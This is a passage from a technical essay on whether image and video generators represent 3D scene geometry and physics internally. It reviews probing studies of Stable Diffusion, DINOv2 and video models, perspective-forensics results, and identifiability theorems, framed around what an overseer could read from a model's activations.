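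In the first version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues also compared how well several formulas predict a trained network's output. On small photographs, the patch theory reached an average r² of 0.30, the Wiener filter 0.41, and their own formula, which takes its neighbourhoods from the data, 0.59. On handwritten digits, the figures were 0.28, 0.47 and 0.49. The patch theory did much worse here than in Kamb and Ganguli's tests. The two papers used different networks, which may explain part of the gap, but the theory's high scores in those earlier tests clearly depend on the set-up. A second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, predicted the first network's output much better than any of the formulas, with an r² of 0.85 on photographs and 0.97 on digits. Trained networks evidently share something that none of these formulas captures, though it need not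 be a model of a scene.

Large transformers do depend on distant information. *Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting* (2025) found that 15 of the 28 layers of DiT-XL/2, a widely studied image generator, put more than half of their attention within 32 positions. Yet replacing all the attention with a local version raised the FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 2.27 to 53.9. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked a DiT-XL model for a golden retriever and limited each image patch to attending to patches at most three positions away. The model drew small dogs that merged smoothly into one another, as one would expect from the patch theory. It drew a much more coherent dog when they allowed full attention only in the middle half of the generation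 process than when they allowed it only before and after.

The network in this experiment had learned to work with full attention and had no chance to adapt, so the sudden change may have caused some of the damage. The sudden change does not as easily explain why full attention mattered most while the choice of class, such as dog or cat, was still open. Local rules appear to handle much of the texture, while something global settles what the object is and where its parts go. That global component could be a three-dimensional model of a dog or a flat template of how dogs usually look in photographs. Some video generators seem to use a similar kind of template for motion, copying the nearest training case.

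### Pictures that look right and break the rules of perspective

Geometric rules can distinguish a template from a scene model because they relate parts of a picture that may be far apart. Edges that are parallel in the scene, such as the two sides of a corridor, must meet at a single vanishing point when extended across the picture. If one lamp lights the scene, a line from any point of a shadow through the point on the object that casts it must pass through the lamp's position in the picture. A generator that used one set of scene variables for the whole picture would tend to satisfy these rules automatically.

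Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested four open image generators. They captioned hundreds of thousands of real photographs of rooms and streets and had the generators make pictures from those captions. To remove images with telltale textures, they trained an ordinary classifier to tell real from generated pictures by their pixels, then kept only the pictures on which it was wrong or did no better than chance. Three other classifiers received only geometric information instead of pixels. The first received the outlines of objects and their shadows, the second the straight lines in the picture, and the third a map of how the camera seems to be tilted at each point.

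The classifiers were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. On indoor pictures where the pixel classifier scored 0.51, the line classifier scored 0.82. On the corresponding outdoor pictures, the camera-tilt classifier scored 0.84. For generated pictures, all three had trained only on Kandinsky's, but they also worked on pictures from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly, Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-α. They did not work on pictures from DeepFloyd.

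A classifier of this kind detects any difference between two collections, including differences that are not errors. Generated rooms might simply contain more straight lines, or show the room from a more central viewpoint. Sarkar and colleagues found that such basic statistics separated the collections better than chance, though less well than the trained classifiers. To identify actual errors, they relied on heat maps of what the classifiers responded to, which highlighted shadows pointing in different directions and walls with conflicting perspective. Perspective and shadow errors also did not always occur together. For about a quarter of the difficult indoor pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, both perspective classifiers classified the picture as generated while the shadow classifier classified it as real. If a single set of variables controlled both perspective and light, one might expect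 the two to go wrong together more often.

Sarkar and colleagues suspected that more data wouldn't fix the problem and that generators would need a new design. Later evidence is patchier. *ControlVP* (2025), which presents a tool for correcting vanishing points, still describes inconsistent ones as a prominent problem in models such as Stable Diffusion. According to PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025), the forensics researcher Hany Farid and his team still check vanishing points and shadows, along with the noise a real camera would leave. *Fill My Mirror* (2026) describes physically consistent mirror reflections as unsolved, and improves them by estimating the visible geometry and projecting it into the mirror.

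One prompt in *GenOlympiad* (2026) is hard to satisfy without working out the scene. It asks for a street photograph with only the front half of a bicycle in the frame and a puddle that reflects the whole bicycle and its rider in a matching position. GPT-Image-2 failed, but Seedream got it right. This is only one prompt, but it shows that at least one current generator can sometimes keep a reflection consistent with an object that is mostly out of view. None of these works repeats the 2023 experiment on current generators, so they don't measure how far the error rate has fallen.

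Bad geometry in the output also doesn't prove that the network lacks geometric variables. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) tested eight vision models trained only on flat images and found that a probe could decode the viewing direction from all of them, even for camera positions it hadn't trained on. One of the eight, PixArt-α, was also among the generators that Sarkar and colleagues studied. Changing the direction that the probe read in PixArt-α altered the objects in the picture but not the view.

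### The same pictures from different variables

Even flawless pictures would not reveal a generator's internal variables, as the two ways of storing a bear illustrate. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Their theorem covers generators that turn two or more independent, random hidden variables into an image. For any such generator, infinitely many others produce exactly the same distribution of images from hidden variables that are all mixtures of the original ones.

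Two variables are enough to see why. Let a be the height of a ball and b the brightness of the light, both measured in standard deviations from their average, independent, and following the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Define

u = (a + b) / √2

v = (a − b) / √2

This rotates the plane of possible values by 45 degrees and reflects it. Because a and b are independent Gaussians with the same spread, their joint distribution is round and this change leaves it the same, so u and v are also independent Gaussians with that spread. A second generator can draw u and v at random, recover a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, and then render the picture just as the first one does. The two generators produce any given picture equally often, so no one could tell from the pictures, however many they had, whether a generator uses a and b or u and v. But in the second generator, raising u by 1 raises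 both the ball's height and the light's brightness by about 0.71.

This mixture is harmless to an overseer with labelled examples, who can train a linear probe to read height perfectly as 0.71u + 0.71v. It misleads only someone who hopes that each internal variable will stand for one thing. Other mixtures are worse. If each point is turned by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, rather than by the same angle everywhere, the cloud still looks the same but the lines of equal height become spirals. When the spirals are tight enough, no weighted sum comes close to recovering the height.

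The theorem shows that such generators exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. Locatello and colleagues note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that the theorem ignores whatever structure real data have, and that some models may naturally settle on the unmixed variables. Networks compute some functions more easily than others, and it would be strange for one to learn a tight spiral for no benefit.

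The network might instead have no single variable for height or light in any coordinates. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares small networks that each draw one image. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary process, and others came from ordinary gradient training to draw the same image. Their outputs matched, but their internal organisation was very different. The paper calls the trained networks' organisation fractured, because information about one thing lies in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent interfere with each other.

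In a picture of bumps and posts under one lamp, a fractured generator might compute the shading of the bumps separately from the direction of the posts' shadows. Both results would be right on familiar pictures. A probe trained to read the light's direction could detect only the shading computation, and changing that computation would move the bright side of the bumps but leave the shadows where they were. The two computations might also imply different light directions in an unusual scene, which is when an overseer most needs the answer. Kumar and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about deep learning in general. Training a network to draw a single picture puts little pressure on it to reuse a variable, so such networks are weak evidence about generators trained on billions of pictures.

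### When one model's variables translate into another's

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Natural Latents* (2025), ask when such a mismatch is impossible. They consider two models that make the same predictions about some observable things, such as the left and right halves of a picture, but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable mediates between the halves if they are independent once its value is fixed. It is redundant if either half alone is enough to work out its value. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

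Suppose L is a natural latent in the first model and M is any variable that mediates in the second. Then M determines L. Once M is fixed, the two halves are independent. L can be computed from either half alone, and the two results always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing M fixes L. If M is itself a natural latent, L determines M by the same argument, so the two variables carry exactly the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that nothing weaker than their conditions guarantees a translation.

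The direction of the light fits these conditions well in a picture with many bumps on each side. If the shapes on the two sides are unrelated, the light is the only link between them, and it can be inferred from either side. The height of a single ball does not fit, because the half without the ball contains no information about it. The ball that fell through the trapdoor is a worse case for an overseer, because no part of the frames shows where it is, so the theorem does not guarantee anything about how a generator would represent it. Separate cameras under the table and behind the box would make the ball's position redundant, but an overseer with those cameras would have little need to read the activations.

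The theorem also doesn't specify the function that maps M to L. M determines L, but the function could be as awkward as the spiral, and someone still has to find it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a generator keeps a mediating variable in any one layer, where a probe could read it.

Whether real networks end up with similar variables is partly an empirical question. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they increasingly do. As vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which items they represent as close together and which as far apart, even though one kind is trained on images and the other on text. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming,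 but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

Gröger and colleagues dispute the evidence itself in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), they object that some of the apparent agreement may arise because larger networks allow more chance correlations. Most of the work also concerns static images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored among models that predict the effects of actions, which are the models closest to the predictor in the vault.

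Even if everyone agreed that models converge, this would help an overseer only up to a point, because of how researchers measure convergence. A common method lists each item's nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many the lists share. The two generators in the rotation example would get a perfect score even though only one has a variable for height, because turning the cloud leaves all distances unchanged. The tight spiral would score badly because it pulls neighbouring points apart. A high score therefore makes the worst kind of scrambling unlikely, so linear probes are more likely to work. But it doesn't identify which weighted sum of activations stands for height, and an overseer can find that only with pictures in which somebody has already measured the height.

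## Training a probe to read scene geometry from an image generator

Once somebody has measured a scene variable in enough pictures, fitting a probe to read it takes little more than a regression. It is harder to show that the probe has found something the generator uses, so the procedure continues after the fit:

1. Choose a scene variable, such as depth, and get labels that give its value in many pictures.
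2. Run the generator on those pictures, or have it generate them, and save the activations of one layer at one denoising step.
3. Fit a probe that predicts the labels from the activations, using only some of the pictures.
4. Score the probe on the remaining pictures.
5. Fit the same kind of probe to something that shouldn't contain the variable, such as the activations of an untrained network, and compare the scores.
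6. Edit the activations so that the probe reads a different value, and check whether the picture changes to match.

### Fitting the weights

Suppose the variable is depth and the probe reads one patch of the picture at a time. Let xᵢ be the activations at patch i and yᵢ the labelled depth, both measured from their averages over the training patches. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, finds the weights w that minimise

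Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error on the training patches. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. If the rows of a matrix X are the xᵢ and y is the column of labels, the best weights are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix.

In a small example, a layer has only two activations, and their sum equals the true depth in metres, relative to the average. The training labels come from a separate depth-estimating network that is wrong by one or two metres. The two held-out patches have measured depths instead.

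| Patch | Activations | True depth | Label | Probe, λ = 0 | Probe, λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, training | 3, 2 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| B, training | −2, −3 | −5 | −6 | −6.0 | −4.1 |
| C, training | −1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| D, held out | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| E, held out | −1, −2 | −3 | −3 | −4.0 | −2.5 |

Here XᵀX has 14 on the diagonal and 11 off it, and Xᵀy is (22, 28). With λ = 0, the weights are (0, 2). This probe doesn't use the first activation, and it reproduces every training label exactly, including the mistaken ones. With λ = 8, the weights are about (0.48, 1.03), closer to the correct (1, 1). The second probe fits the training labels less well, but the root-mean-square error (RMSE) on the held-out patches falls from 1.6 metres to 0.8. Guessing the average depth every time would give an RMSE of 2.5 metres.

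Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations per patch, so a probe has many more ways to fit mistakes. Researchers usually choose λ on a third set of pictures, separate from the training and test pictures. All the patches from one picture should go in the same set, because neighbouring patches of the same floor are nearly identical.

Scoring a probe on its training pictures can still be a useful quick check. *Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) describes a probe trained for 30 steps on a single sample of six views and scored on that same sample. It did about five times better with features from Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with random noise of the same size. The features therefore contain structure that the noise lacks, but this test can't show that the probe works on other scenes. The paper's main probes are trained for longer and tested for generalisation.

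### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, applied the whole procedure to Stable Diffusion v1.4, which was trained without explicit depth information. They generated 1,000 images, each in 15 denoising steps from a different prompt and different starting noise. Nobody can measure the depth of a generated scene, so they took the labels from two other networks. MiDaS estimated relative depth, and TRACER outlined the most prominent object, which they treated as the foreground. They discarded offensive or corrupted images, images without depth such as black-and-white comic art, and images in which TRACER found no object. Of the 617 that remained, they used 246 for training and 371 for testing.

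Stable Diffusion's denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to a coarse grid in its first half (the encoder) and expands it again in its second half (the decoder). Chen and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for each of the network's 16 self-attention layers at each denoising step, making 240 probes for each variable. In a layer with a 16 × 16 grid and 1,280 activations per position, the depth probe applies the same 1,280 weights at every position. Each prediction covers 32 × 32 pixels of the final image.

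They scored the foreground probes by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1. They scored the depth probes by root-mean-square error (RMSE). MiDaS gives relative depth rather than metres, so these errors can be interpreted only by comparison with a baseline. The figures for the trained denoiser are averages over the decoder's attention layers, while those for the random denoiser are the best it reached.

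| What the probe reads | Foreground, step 5 (Dice, higher is better) | Foreground, step 15 | Depth, step 5 (RMSE, lower is better) | Depth, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder's attention layer | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoiser with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The autoencoder row is a control for the possibility that a probe on the denoiser is only reading the latent that went in. At step 15, much of the foreground can be read from the autoencoder too, so the late foreground scores are little evidence about the denoiser. For depth, however, a linear probe on the autoencoder does hardly better than one on random weights. The finished latent must still contain depth information in some form, since the decoder turns it into a picture from which MiDaS can estimate depth, but the denoiser converts that information into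 a form that a linear probe can read.

Probe scores rose steeply over the first five denoising steps and then levelled off. One probe outlined the main object at step 2, when the decoded latent still looked like noise to a person. Another showed the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS, run on the decoded latents, could not do so until step 11. The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because MiDaS was trained on clear pictures and the probe was trained on activations at that exact noise level. Running MiDaS on the model's own estimate of the clean image at step 5 would be a harder test for the probe.

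The location of the depth information in the network is also consistent with the evidence on local patches. Chen and colleagues found weaker representations of depth and foreground in the convolutional layers. These representations improved only in layers where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8, so that a 3 × 3 neighbourhood covers a large part of the picture. The researchers suggest that inferring depth requires information from the whole image.

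### Moving an object by editing activations

To test whether Stable Diffusion uses the information the probes read, Chen and colleagues tried to move the foreground object. For each of the 371 test images, they made five new masks by shifting the original 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in an image 512 pixels wide. They then generated the image again from the same prompt and noise, pausing at the layers they wanted to edit to adjust the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted mask. They edited the attention layers in the decoder half of the network during the first five steps, because later edits could no longer move the object effectively.

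TRACER then outlined the object in each new image. The median Dice coefficient between this outline and the shifted mask was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the outline of the original image. For depth, the researchers shifted the whole depth map in the same way and edited all the attention layers in the first three steps. The median error against the shifted map fell from 1.02 to 0.63. They also produced a short sequence of a motorcycle moving across the picture by shifting the mask a little further each time.

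These results are good evidence that the generator uses the layout information the probes found, but weaker evidence that it uses depth as a third dimension. Shifting a depth map sideways mostly rearranges things within the picture, and a network with only flat templates of objects could respond to that too.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing depth itself. Chen and colleagues copied one object's depth values to a second place in the depth map and then increased the copy's distance. A second object appeared there in the generated images, and as its distance increased, it became blurred in some images and smaller in another. However, they had already shrunk the distant copy in the map to match perspective, so its smaller size in the image doesn't show that the network applied perspective. They also had to edit each map by hand, which made it hard to score the experiment across the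 whole test set.

The main experiment uses an unedited image as its baseline. Random edits of the same size would be a more demanding comparison, because they would show how much of the effect depends on the direction the probe found. The edits also weren't confined to a single direction. With a linear probe, ordinary gradient steps change the activations only along the probe's weights, but Chen and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each activation's change separately.

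Using TRACER to judge the result adds another network's errors. *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies interventions on the newer generator FLUX.1, used human annotators instead. They saw an original image and an edited one made from the same starting noise, without being told which was which, and answered one multiple-choice question about the pair. Five of the ten experiments had three annotators, whose agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.71 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The other five had only one annotator. The researchers looked through about 2,000 features and picked cases that suggested a testable hypothesis, before knowing whether the edits would work.

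An intervention can also fail where a probe succeeds. In PixArt-α, a probe could read the viewing direction, but an intervention failed to change it. The probe's score alone would have suggested that editing the generator's internal representation could change the viewing direction.

### Shadows, supports and occlusion in photographs

Depth is only one of the variables a scene model would need. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested seven in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (first circulated as *What Does Stable Diffusion Know about the 3D Scene?*). They used real photographs from annotated datasets and asked yes-or-no questions about pairs of regions, such as whether a shadow belongs to a particular person, whether a table supports a sheet of paper, or whether two visible pieces are parts of the same partly hidden sofa.

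The researchers encoded each photograph as a latent, added noise and ran the denoiser on it once, then averaged the activations over each region. The probe's input was the difference between the two regions' averages, or the absolute difference for questions where the order of the regions doesn't matter, such as whether they lie on the same plane. The probe was a linear support vector machine, which finds the weighted sum of its inputs that best separates the "yes" pairs from the "no" pairs. For each question, they used 400 photographs for training and 100 for choosing the layer, the noise level and the strength of the penalty on the weights. They then tested the best combination on up to 1,000 other photographs. The separate test set was essential because, with 8 layers and about 50 noise levels to choose from, some combinations could do well on the 100 photographs by chance.

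The table gives the AUC on the test photographs as a percentage, so that guessing scores 50.

| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| Perpendicular planes | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Same material | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |
| One supports the other | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Object and its shadow | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
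| Same object, split by occlusion | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Which is farther away | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |

Stable Diffusion did well on planes, support, shadows and depth, and less well on material and occlusion. Zhan and colleagues point out that the weaker scores could mean either that the network doesn't model these properties well or that it stores them in a form a linear probe can't read. Of the seven questions, the occlusion question is closest to the case of the ball behind the box, because the answer depends on how an object continues where it is hidden.

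DINOv2 matches Stable Diffusion on nearly every question, although it was trained on unlabelled images and never learned to generate them. VQGAN, an older generator, does worst throughout. Readable geometry is therefore not unique to models that learn to generate images, contrary to what a simple version of analysis by synthesis might suggest. DINOv2's results aren't evidence against a scene model in Stable Diffusion, since different kinds of training could lead models to learn the same variables.

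For all seven questions, the best layer in Stable Diffusion was the third decoder layer counting from the output. The best noise level varied but was always in the lower part of the range, where most of the photograph is still readable. In Chen and colleagues' early steps, the input was almost entirely noise. Their experiment therefore measures how early the network settles the layout of a picture it is generating, while this one measures how well it interprets a picture that already exists.

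### When lower in the picture means nearer

The depth scores in the table are suspiciously high for every network. One reason may be that people take most photographs standing up. If a level camera is at height h above a flat floor and has focal length f, measured in pixels, the floor r pixels below the horizon is at depth

D = f·h / r

With a camera 1.5 metres above the floor and a focal length of 500 pixels, the floor 250 pixels below the horizon is 3 metres away, and the floor 100 pixels below it is 7.5 metres away. A probe could correctly rank points on the floor by distance using only their vertical position in the image.

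Labels from MiDaS make this shortcut even easier to learn, because MiDaS outputs relative inverse depth, and the floor's inverse depth, 1/D = r / (f·h), is linear in r. If the activations encode which row a patch is in, a linear probe can read the floor's inverse depth from that row. Training might teach a network where each patch is without teaching it anything about depth, so comparing against an untrained network doesn't rule out the shortcut. A better baseline fits the same probe to each patch's row and column, to show how much the activations add. Position alone couldn't explain how Chen and colleagues' probes picked out limbs and chair legs in varied places, but a position baseline would show how much of the depth score it does explain.

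In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) trained probes to produce full maps of depth and surface direction, and found that some networks seemed to rely on such shortcuts. The depth maps from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, were blurry and seemed to contain little more than the rule that "floor pixels are close". Stable Diffusion did much better, second only to DINOv2, and its maps included details such as chair legs.

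CLIP's maps of surface direction looked blurry but plausible for rooms, where floors nearly always face up. They were clearly wrong for single objects, which people photograph in many more poses. Objects in unusual positions are therefore a good test for a position shortcut. CLIP's errors also make OpenCLIP's 99.2 in the table look less impressive, although OpenCLIP is a much larger network of the same kind. El Banani and colleagues argue that dense maps are a better test than yes-or-no questions, which are easier to answer from where things usually appear.

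El Banani and colleagues also tested whether a network represents the same surface point in the same way from different viewpoints. Given two photographs of one object, they matched each patch in the first to the patch with the most similar features in the second, without using a probe. Stable Diffusion was among the best networks when the viewpoint changed little and among the worst when it changed a lot. On chairs seen from different sides, it tended to confuse one leg with another, or one corner of the seat with another. Its features seemed to combine the type of part with its position in the picture, as in "the chair leg on the right". The researchers suspect a link to a known fault of 3D models built with diffusion models, in which an animal sometimes has several faces.

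They conclude that current networks are consistent within a view but lack 3D consistency. The matching test is strict, though. The distance from the camera to a chair leg changes when the camera moves, so a network that represents this distance correctly should have different features for the leg in the two pictures. The network could still have a model of the scene, but one that needs a fitted readout to separate the leg's identity from its distance. The confusion between left and right legs is harder to explain this way, and is a mistake we would expect from a flat template.

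### Letting the readout learn more

A linear probe can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. El Banani and colleagues see no reason why a network should encode depth linearly, or in one layer, so their probe is a small nonlinear network that combines several layers. But a good score from a more powerful probe is weaker evidence that the generator computes depth. MiDaS can estimate depth from a picture's pixels, so a sufficiently powerful probe could do the same from any activations that preserve the picture, even if the generator had never computed depth.

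*StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023) reports that StyleGAN, a generator that predates the diffusion models, has easily accessible internal representations of depth, surface direction, surface colour and shading, even though its training included no maps of these properties. Researchers could get such maps just by searching for a suitable offset to StyleGAN's internal code, but they had not found a comparable code in diffusion models.

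Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, therefore used a small adapter called LoRA. It keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, so that an activation a produces

output = W·a + U·V·a

A matrix with 1,280 rows and columns contains about 1.6 million numbers. Multiplying a two-column matrix by a two-row matrix gives a correction of the same size from only 5,120 numbers. With such corrections, called adapters, in its attention layers, Stable Diffusion outputs a map of depth or surface direction instead of a picture, using the same decoder. As few as 250 labelled images were enough to train the adapters, and the smallest adapter had 0.04% as many weights as Stable Diffusion.

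The adapters worked on several kinds of generator but largely failed on a version of StyleGAN trained on the varied photographs of ImageNet. They produced only crude maps of depth and surface direction, and could not recover surface colour or shading. This generator also made poor pictures. Across three versions of Stable Diffusion and several generators of faces, those that made better pictures also yielded more accurate maps. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the adapters recover knowledge the generators already had. This is plausible, because 250 images are very few for learning to estimate depth from scratch. But a better generator might also be a better starting point for learning a new task. El Banani and colleagues avoided fine-tuning because of this ambiguity. A typical adapter for Stable Diffusion has 1.59 million weights, over a thousand times as many as Chen and colleagues'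 depth probe.

Fine-tuning the generator itself gives the best results. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, added a small proportion of vision tasks to the training data of Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. The resulting model, Vision Banana, takes a photograph and a written instruction and draws the answer as an image. For depth, they first convert the distance d in metres to a number between 0 and 1,

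f(d) = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

which gives 0.17 at 1 metre, 0.75 at 10 metres and 0.99 at 100 metres. Each number then becomes a colour on a path from black to white along the edges of the colour cube. Most of the path covers nearby distances, where accuracy matters most, and anyone can convert the colours in the output back to metres.

Averaged across four standard datasets, 92.9% of Vision Banana's depth values were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, compared with 91.8% for Depth Anything 3, a leading specialised model. It did less well on street scenes from the nuScenes dataset, scoring 64.3% against 84.0% for UniK3D, another specialised model. Its images remained about as good as the original generator's. People preferred them in 53.5% of comparisons on one benchmark and 47.8% on another.

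Gabeur and colleagues infer that Nano Banana Pro already had the representations and that tuning only made them accessible. The model works on real photographs even though all the depth examples came from computer simulations. This supports their inference, because much of the model's information about real rooms and streets probably came from its original training. But even a small share of a very large training mixture can be a lot of examples, and the tuning could have built a depth estimator out of more general visual features. Applying the same tuning to a network that had never learned to generate images would help show which explanation is right.

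Video generators can also be the starting point. *Video Generative Models as Geometry Learner* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats a photograph as the first frame of a video and trains the generator to produce its depth map and surface directions as the next frames. The resulting model, GeoNeXt, fine-tunes the denoiser of Stable Video Diffusion on 59,000 synthetic images. On the ETH3D dataset, its average relative depth error was 5.6%, against 13.1% for Depth Anything V2, which was trained on 62.6 million images. On indoor scenes from NYUv2, Depth Anything V2 did better, with 4.5% against 5.3%. Lotus-G, an image generator fine-tuned on the same number of samples as GeoNeXt, had errors of 5.9% on ETH3D and 5.4% on NYUv2, so starting from video helped only slightly with still pictures.

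These tuned models are limited as a tool for overseers because they take a finished picture as input. Anyone could run them on a generator's output, but they can't determine anything about the scene that the picture leaves ambiguous. Although they are evidence about what generators learn in training, an overseer would need access to a generator's activations to read what it represents about the scene it is currently producing.

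Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, chose an intermediate readout. They left several video generators unchanged and trained a transformer with four attention blocks to predict 3D positions, depth and camera movement from the generators' activations. To measure how much the probe could do on its own, they also trained it on DINOv2 features, which were computed separately for each frame, so any link between frames had to come from the probe. They used Fast3R, a network trained specifically to reconstruct 3D scenes, as an upper reference.

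On large, cluttered scenes, the error in 3D positions (on the paper's scale) was 1.05 for the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, 1.38 for Fast3R and 2.81 for DINOv2. On videos of single objects, which Fast3R's training had included, Fast3R did slightly better than Wan, with an error of 0.26 against Wan's 0.28. The probe clearly couldn't have reached Wan's scores with features like DINOv2's, so those scores depend at least partly on Wan's own features. Middle layers gave the best results in every video generator the paper tested, as they did in Stable Diffusion.

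### When another model supplies the labels

Huang and colleagues took their labels from VGGT, another 3D reconstruction network, and their probe is a smaller network of similar design. VGGT received all the frames of each video while the probe received four, so the labels are more accurate than the probe could easily be. The comparison between generators is fair in that all had the same labels and probe. But the scores measure agreement with VGGT, including any mistakes it makes consistently.

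Chen and colleagues' scores likewise measure agreement with MiDaS and TRACER, and those of Du and colleagues measure agreement with several other networks. A readout can be more accurate than its labels. In the small ridge example, the label for patch C was 2 metres, the truth was 0, and the better probe predicted 0.5. A researcher with only the labels would have counted the improvement as an error. Du and colleagues show what may be real cases, including a ceiling lamp that appears in the recovered map of surface directions but not in the labelling network's map.

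Filtering adds a bias that matters more to an overseer. Chen and colleagues reasonably discarded corrupted images because MiDaS is unreliable on them. But the generator's internal layout might also differ from its output in those images, so the probe's score applies only to scenes that another network could already interpret.

Photographs with sensor measurements or human annotations avoid this dependence, as do simulated scenes, whose exact geometry is known. Neither provides labels for newly generated images. A researcher can fit a probe on measured scenes and then apply it during generation, but this assumes that the generator represents depth in the same way in both cases. Researchers can test that assumption by using the probe to edit the generator's activations. If the probe tracks something other than depth during generation, the edits should change something other than depth in the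 image.

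## Reading motion and physics from a video generator

Video generators often produce motion that breaks physical laws, yet linear probes can read a ball's speed and direction, and even the strength of gravity, from their activations. This raises a puzzle that still pictures don't, because a network with those quantities available should produce more realistic motion.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied the failures under controlled conditions in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained generators on clips from a two-dimensional simulator, in which simple shapes move and collide according to laws such as inertia and conservation of energy. The generators handled motion like that in their training clips almost perfectly and improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements. But they failed on motion outside their training range, and scaling alone did not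 fix this.

In these failures the generators imitated the closest training example. Similarity in colour mattered most, then size, then velocity, then shape, so a generator trained on red balls and blue squares would tend to treat a blue ball like one of the squares. These networks had trained only on simple shapes, though, so copying may have been enough to fit almost all of their training data. Training on millions of real videos puts more pressure on a generator to learn something general.

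But general-purpose generators also get physics wrong. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with footage of real events. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, cite it for the finding that a video's realism correlates only weakly with its physical correctness. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, review it alongside newer benchmarks and report that, across these benchmarks, generated videos look plausible but fail under closer inspection. Commercial generators beat open ones on some of these benchmarks, but the rankings on others are mixed.

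### Surprise as prediction error

Many tests of what video networks have learned about physics borrow a method from developmental psychology. Infants tend to look longer at events that should be impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The benchmark IntPhys applies this idea to matched pairs of computer-generated clips. One clip in each pair is normal, and in the other an object vanishes, changes shape or jumps to a different path, often while a screen hides it.

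Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used this method on V-JEPA, a network from Meta that doesn't generate video. V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns frames into vectors, and a predictor, which estimates the vectors for missing parts of a video. The researchers gave it the first frames of a clip and measured the error in its prediction of the rest:

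surprise = ‖predicted vectors − encoder's vectors for the actual frames‖

In each pair, the clip with the higher surprise is taken as the model's answer for which one is impossible. V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of IntPhys pairs, 66% of GRASP pairs and 62% of InfLevel pairs, without any training on these tests. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

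A smaller version of V-JEPA did not significantly beat untrained networks at detecting impossible collisions or solid objects passing through each other. But it scored over 70% on each IntPhys property after training on only 128 hours of unique video.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned representation space is the key to learning this kind of physics, though they allow that pixel prediction might also work in principle. A network that predicts representation vectors can leave out unpredictable details, such as the flicker of leaves, that a network predicting pixels has to account for. If their conclusion is right, a video generator, which must produce all the detail, is an unpromising place to look for such knowledge of physics.

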